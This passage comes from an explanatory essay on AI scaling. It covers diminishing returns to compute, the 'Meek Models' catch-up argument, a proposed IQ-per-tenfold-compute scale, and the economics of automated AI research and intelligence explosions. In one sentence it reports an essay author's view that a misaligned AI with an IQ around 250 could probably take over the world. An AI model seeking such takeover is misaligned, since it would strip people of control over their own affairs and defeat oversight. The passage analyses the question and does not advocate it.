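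The best reply to the pessimist is that how far scaling remains worthwhile depends on the value of each improvement. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on a model, and each further tenfold increase in spending produces an improvement worth $200 billion. The next two steps would be worthwhile, since they cost another $9 billion and $90 billion, but the third would not, since it costs $900 billion. If every improvement were worth $2 trillion, the developer would take the third step but not the fourth, which would cost $9 trillion. But if each improvement were worth ten times as much as the one before, every step would be worthwhile, and the developer would stop only when it ran short of chips, electricity or data.

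According to Ord, early advocates of scaling, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, were so impressed by these laws because the potential payoff was so large. Spending could still grow thousands of times over, and a system that replaced more than half of human labour would justify it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* similarly argues that a $100,000 inference query may be a bargain if it solves a research problem that a $100 query can't.

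The pessimist's argument is also incomplete because nobody knows what loss a superintelligent model would have. Knowing how fast costs rise isn't enough to show that the money would run out before a model reached that loss.

### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use diminishing returns to argue that the biggest spender will lose its lead. By "meek" models they mean ones with small, fixed budgets. Their argument runs:

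1. All developers train models to predict the same fixed distribution of text, so every model's loss approaches the same floor.
2. Better hardware and methods become available to everyone.
3. Near the floor, even an enormous difference in compute makes little difference to the loss.
4. Therefore meek models will come to perform almost as well as the best ones.

They use a version of the Chinchilla law:

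L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year, hardware gives each of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the difference between their losses is

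gap = 0.85·(3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The last column below shows how long the meek developer needs to match the model the leader has in that year.

| Years since the equal start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss (nats per token) | Meek developer's delay (years) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 |
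| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 18.6 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its budget. By year 20, that budget would roughly equal the world's annual economic output, so its growth would have to slow long before then. Gundlach and colleagues find that slower growth after the first five years hardly changes the gap.

Although the gap in loss shrinks, the time the meek developer needs to match the leader's newest model grows without limit. The leader has lost its advantage if a hundredth of a nat makes no practical difference, but if its newest model can do things that older ones can't, it keeps those abilities to itself for longer and longer.

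Gundlach and colleagues also judge the gap by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after 20 years. Even 220 tokens is only a couple of paragraphs, though a person would need much more text than an ideal observer.

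### Testing the fixed objective

Convergence in loss follows almost automatically from the first premise, because two curves that fall towards the same floor must eventually meet. The argument therefore depends on whether developers share a fixed objective and whether loss near the floor measures what people care about.

Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about their model for AI systems that learn through reinforcement learning or from data the systems generate themselves. Such training changes what a system learns as well as how well it learns it. For example, the floor set by human text doesn't limit a system that learns by checking its own proofs. This uncertainty is now a serious limitation of their model because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen faster since developers began training reasoning models this way.

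Gundlach and colleagues discuss competition as another exception to diminishing returns. In a game, the relevant output is how often a player wins. Chess programs have historically gained 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year would pull ahead of a fixed-budget rival by about 134 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues note that diminishing returns may reappear as players approach perfect play. War, markets and computer security have no known equivalent of perfect play close to current ability.

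The second premise is also doubtful. Companies keep some of their methods secret, and methods may help large models more than small ones. In their study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and others estimate yearly gains in pretraining at about 2.5-fold at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. With those rates in the formula above, the meek model still catches up, but much more slowly, and the gap after ten years is 0.25 nats instead of 0.09.

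The market data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and the gap in their MMLU-Pro scores narrowed quickly. This shows that cheap access to good models is spreading, but another company had usually paid to train them. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. A brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), calls the evidence suggestive but sparse.

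Even if all the premises hold, they concern only the gap between developers. Every model in the calculation keeps improving. No person could predict text with the lowest error possible for a model, so that limit isn't the limit of human ability. Models trained with less compute could still reach superintelligence, a few years after the leading ones.

### IQ as the logarithm of compute

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, tries to put people and machines on one scale. Its argument runs:

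1. As effective compute grows, a model's chance of success at a given task follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Going from 10% to 90% takes about one tenfold increase.
2. On a single question in an IQ test, people's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in IQ. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 50 points on average.
3. Therefore a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.
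4. Therefore going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 takes 18 tenfold increases, more than physics and engineering are likely to allow.

The second premise comes from item response theory, a method for designing tests. It assumes that a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where s sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 81.

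Now suppose the same question also gives a logistic curve for AI models when θ is the logarithm of compute. A person and a model with equal chances of success must then satisfy

s1·(IQ − b1) = s2·(log10(C) − b2)

so IQ is a straight-line function of log10(C), with a slope of s2/s1. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes 50 IQ points for people and one tenfold increase for models, the slope is 50 points per tenfold.

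This step is valid only if people and models answer the same questions and the slope is the same for every question. The essay compares typical AI benchmarks with typical IQ questions. The score on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions rises more gradually than the score on any one of its questions, so the estimate of 50 points would be too low. Models also have uneven abilities, so one exchange rate may not apply to both mathematics and urban planning. The author recognises much of this, gives a range of 25 to 100 points, and suggests measuring the curves with unpublished questions.

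More direct evidence suggests a figure below that range. The essay cites the TrackingAI project, in which the best models' scores on unpublished IQ tests rose by 15 to 20 points a year, from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. The author estimates that effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so the gain is 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase. The author treats this gain as a lower limit because uneven abilities hold back a model's total score. The Redwood Research estimate mentioned earlier, a little over one standard deviation, is also about 15 IQ points. Besides the exam results, Redwood's evidence includes o1-preview, o1 and o3, each of which beat the previous model by about one standard deviation on competitive programming and on AIME.

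### Test design and the shape of the curves

A commenter on the essay objects that the shape of benchmark curves comes from how people design the tests. Nobody releases a test that current models already pass, and designers make each test hard enough that models won't master it for a while. Scores would then start low, rise and flatten whatever the true rate of progress.

The author replies that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width on a logarithmic compute axis, but lopsided and very different in width on an ordinary one. The logarithm therefore gives the simpler description. This is a good reason to prefer a logarithmic axis to a linear one, but it only partly answers the objection. Effective compute has grown about tenfold each year, so a test that lasts a year spans about one tenfold increase. If designers aim for tests that last a year or so, that alone will make the widths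 match on the logarithmic axis.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same questions to models that differ only in training compute. The earlier Llama comparisons come close to this test. In them, the gain was smallest among the largest models, so the exchange rate may not be constant.

The human side of the scale has a similar weakness. According to the essay, IQ scores based on rank and scores based on item response theory agree between about 70 and 145, and good data run out above that. There are far too few people for an IQ of 1000 to be a rank, so the score has meaning only if someone could write harder and harder questions up to that level and the formula would still work for them.

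### How far the physical limits reach

The author estimates that about five of the 18 tenfold increases could come from better processors before they reach the Landauer limit, and guesses that five more could come from better algorithms. The other eight would have to come from more power and equipment. Data centres already use about 1% of the world's electricity, so more than two of these eight would require dramatic economic growth. Training data would also have to grow by about nine orders of magnitude. The author expects AI systems to have IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming in the early 2030s, and lower IQs in fields where new data are hard to produce.

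But superintelligence doesn't require an IQ of 1000. On the usual scale, the highest expected IQ among eight billion people is about 195, so a system at 300 would be about 100 points above that. The next table compares targets of 300 and 1000. The starting point for the 300 target is 130 because a leading 2026 model had that score on TrackingAI.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases from IQ 100 to 1000 | Tenfold increases from IQ 130 to 300 |
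|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 60 | 11 |
| 25 | 36 | 7 |
| 50 | 18 | 3 |
| 100 | 9 | 2 |

The essay allows for a total of about 12 tenfold increases without dramatic economic growth. Reaching IQ 300 would take little more than a quarter of them if each added 50 IQ points, and nearly all of them if each added 15.

The author stresses that a 100-point IQ gap would be decisive. If every 50 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 81, 100 points multiplies them by about 6,600. The stronger mind would then succeed about 99% of the time on problems that the weaker one solves only 1% of the time. In a conflict, it could choose a situation where the outcome depended on such problems. The author thinks that an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its developers failed to align its goals with human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, gaining 100 points takes about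 two years.

The logarithmic scale also reverses the Meek Models result. If the leader's compute advantage grows 3.6-fold a year, its lead grows by about 28 IQ points every year. The two arguments describe the same growth in compute but differ on which output matters.

### The puzzle of human variation

People differ in ability far more than their brains differ in size or energy use. The range within three standard deviations of average IQ is 90 points, from 55 to 145. At 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that range corresponds to about a 63-fold difference. Estimates of the standard deviation in the number of neurons in the human cortex run from 10% to 17%, so neuron counts differ only about two- to threefold over the same range. At that rate, a threefold difference would account for only 24 points.

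*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) raised this puzzle four years before the IQ essay. In machine learning, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the parameters or data by a constant factor, but people don't seem to differ from one another by such factors in either.

One possible answer is that brain volume is a poor measure of the computation that matters. The IQ essay suggests that most neurons handle vision, movement and other unconscious tasks. If only a small share does the abstract thinking that IQ tests measure, that share could vary widely between people with brains of similar size. Another possible answer is that brains of similar size differ in efficiency. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Scaling laws vs individual differences* lists the insulation of nerve fibres, the cells' energy supply, general health and the number of harmful mutations among the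 likely causes.

If efficiency explains the differences between brains, then differences worth a factor of 60 in compute can arise with almost no extra hardware or energy, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve AI through better methods. But if the differences come mostly from harmful mutations and poor health, they only show how much damage faults do to a good design. Repairing those faults would bring a brain up to its normal best, but would teach us little about how to go beyond it.

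The simplest explanation may be that 50 points per tenfold increase in compute is the wrong rate for people. The puzzle would then be evidence against the essay's common scale. But a lower rate makes the mismatch worse, because at 15 points the human range would correspond to a millionfold difference in compute.

### Self-improvement and falling research productivity

Each of these arguments takes progress in methods as given, but if AI systems do the research themselves, progress in one generation could speed up the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, focused on the returns a system gets from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He counted human evolution as evidence against sharply diminishing returns, because a human brain is only three or four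 times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. He relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found falling research productivity in one field after another. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more effort than the last, and self-improvement may slow down instead of accelerating.

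Progress can continue even as research productivity falls, because the amount of research can grow too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can even accelerate in calendar time while each further improvement needs more work. Over about four decades, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of the result. The growth in transistors didn't automatically supply more researchers, but if AI research were automated, improvements in AI could directly increase the amount of research that goes into further improvements.

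### The condition for acceleration

Suppose hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research. Let S be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the software, with

A ∝ S^r

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research with fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency (r > 1).

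Suppose a company has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of effort, and its AI workforce takes a year to reach 2,000. The next doubling requires 2,000 more researcher-years, twice as much work. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1.5, the first doubling made the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce is 2.8 times as large and finishes the second doubling in 71% of the time the first took. If r is 0.75, the workforce is only 1.7 times as large and needs 19% more time than the first took.

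| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months taken, r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards, r = 1.5 | Months taken, r = 0.75 | Efficiency afterwards, r = 0.75 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12 | 2.8× | 12 | 1.7× |
| Second | 8.5 | 8× | 14.3 | 2.8× |
| Third | 6 | 23× | 17 | 4.8× |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 64× | 20.2 | 8× |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. Below the threshold, efficiency still grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Above it, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 41 months. That can't happen, so in practice r must fall or some other limit must apply.

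Progress can accelerate even when the returns to intelligence are logarithmic. If each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 50 IQ points, a 64-fold gain adds about 90. With r at 1.5, those 90 points arrive in two and a half years, and the number gained per month keeps rising. With r at 0.75, the first 45 points take more than five years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability must both pass a threshold.

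Estimates of r are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes earlier evidence on returns to software research as consistent with such growth but inconclusive.

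### Whether the loop is strong enough today

People still do part of the research, so the current feedback is weaker than in the fully automated case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether it can already sustain an acceleration. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better methods) > 1

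They use 1 for the first number because methods improve about threefold a year and research effort grows at about the same rate. They use 6.5 for the third, which corresponds to 15 ECI points per tenfold gain in efficiency. The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

A 10% improvement in methods adds about 0.62 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, effort grows by 5.6%, which eventually improves methods by another 5.6%. Successive improvements shrink toward zero. If each point raised effort by 18%, the second improvement would be about 11%, and each later one would be larger.

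Cunningham and colleagues base the 9% on experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, since the 16th root of 4 is about 1.09. The researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

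The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list several figures for the rate at which methods improve, and their formula gives a different threshold for each:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, even 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

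Diminishing returns to compute affect the third number. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better methods raise capability as much as an equal gain in training compute. Between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, capability rose by about 5 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, each point would have to raise research effort by 46%. If returns to scale are falling among the largest models, self-improvement is also harder.

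Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. Each ECI point has probably helped research more in recent models than in early ones, so a two-year average may understate the current effect. In tests at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

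In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters have been more doubtful. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave an 8% chance.

### Bottlenecks in automated research

An acceleration can start and then stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose running a model involves two necessary steps whose costs add up:

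1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If two steps of a process use equal resources and AI nearly eliminates the resources needed for the second, overall efficiency at most doubles. The first step then accounts for nearly all the remaining resource use. Some parts also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth.

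*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that spurts of progress will come where agents can cheaply try many changes and keep what works, as with the prompts or software set-up around a model. Progress in pretraining may depend on careful human thought, because it takes a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at full scale. METR's test of agents on a small language model is consistent with this, since the agents' gains flattened sooner than people's.

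Experiments also need chips, and fixed hardware limits how many the AI researchers can run. How serious this limit is depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. If researchers can extrapolate from small runs, the limit is much looser. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive. Time is also a constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

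The supply of hardware can also grow. Developers earn more money from better models and can spend it on chips and data for the next models. This loop is slower than software research because factories and power stations take years to build, but it could keep progress going after the software loop weakens.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at speeding up training, programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. Self-improvement would then accelerate without producing superintelligence, at least until the narrow systems discovered a method that helped with everything else.
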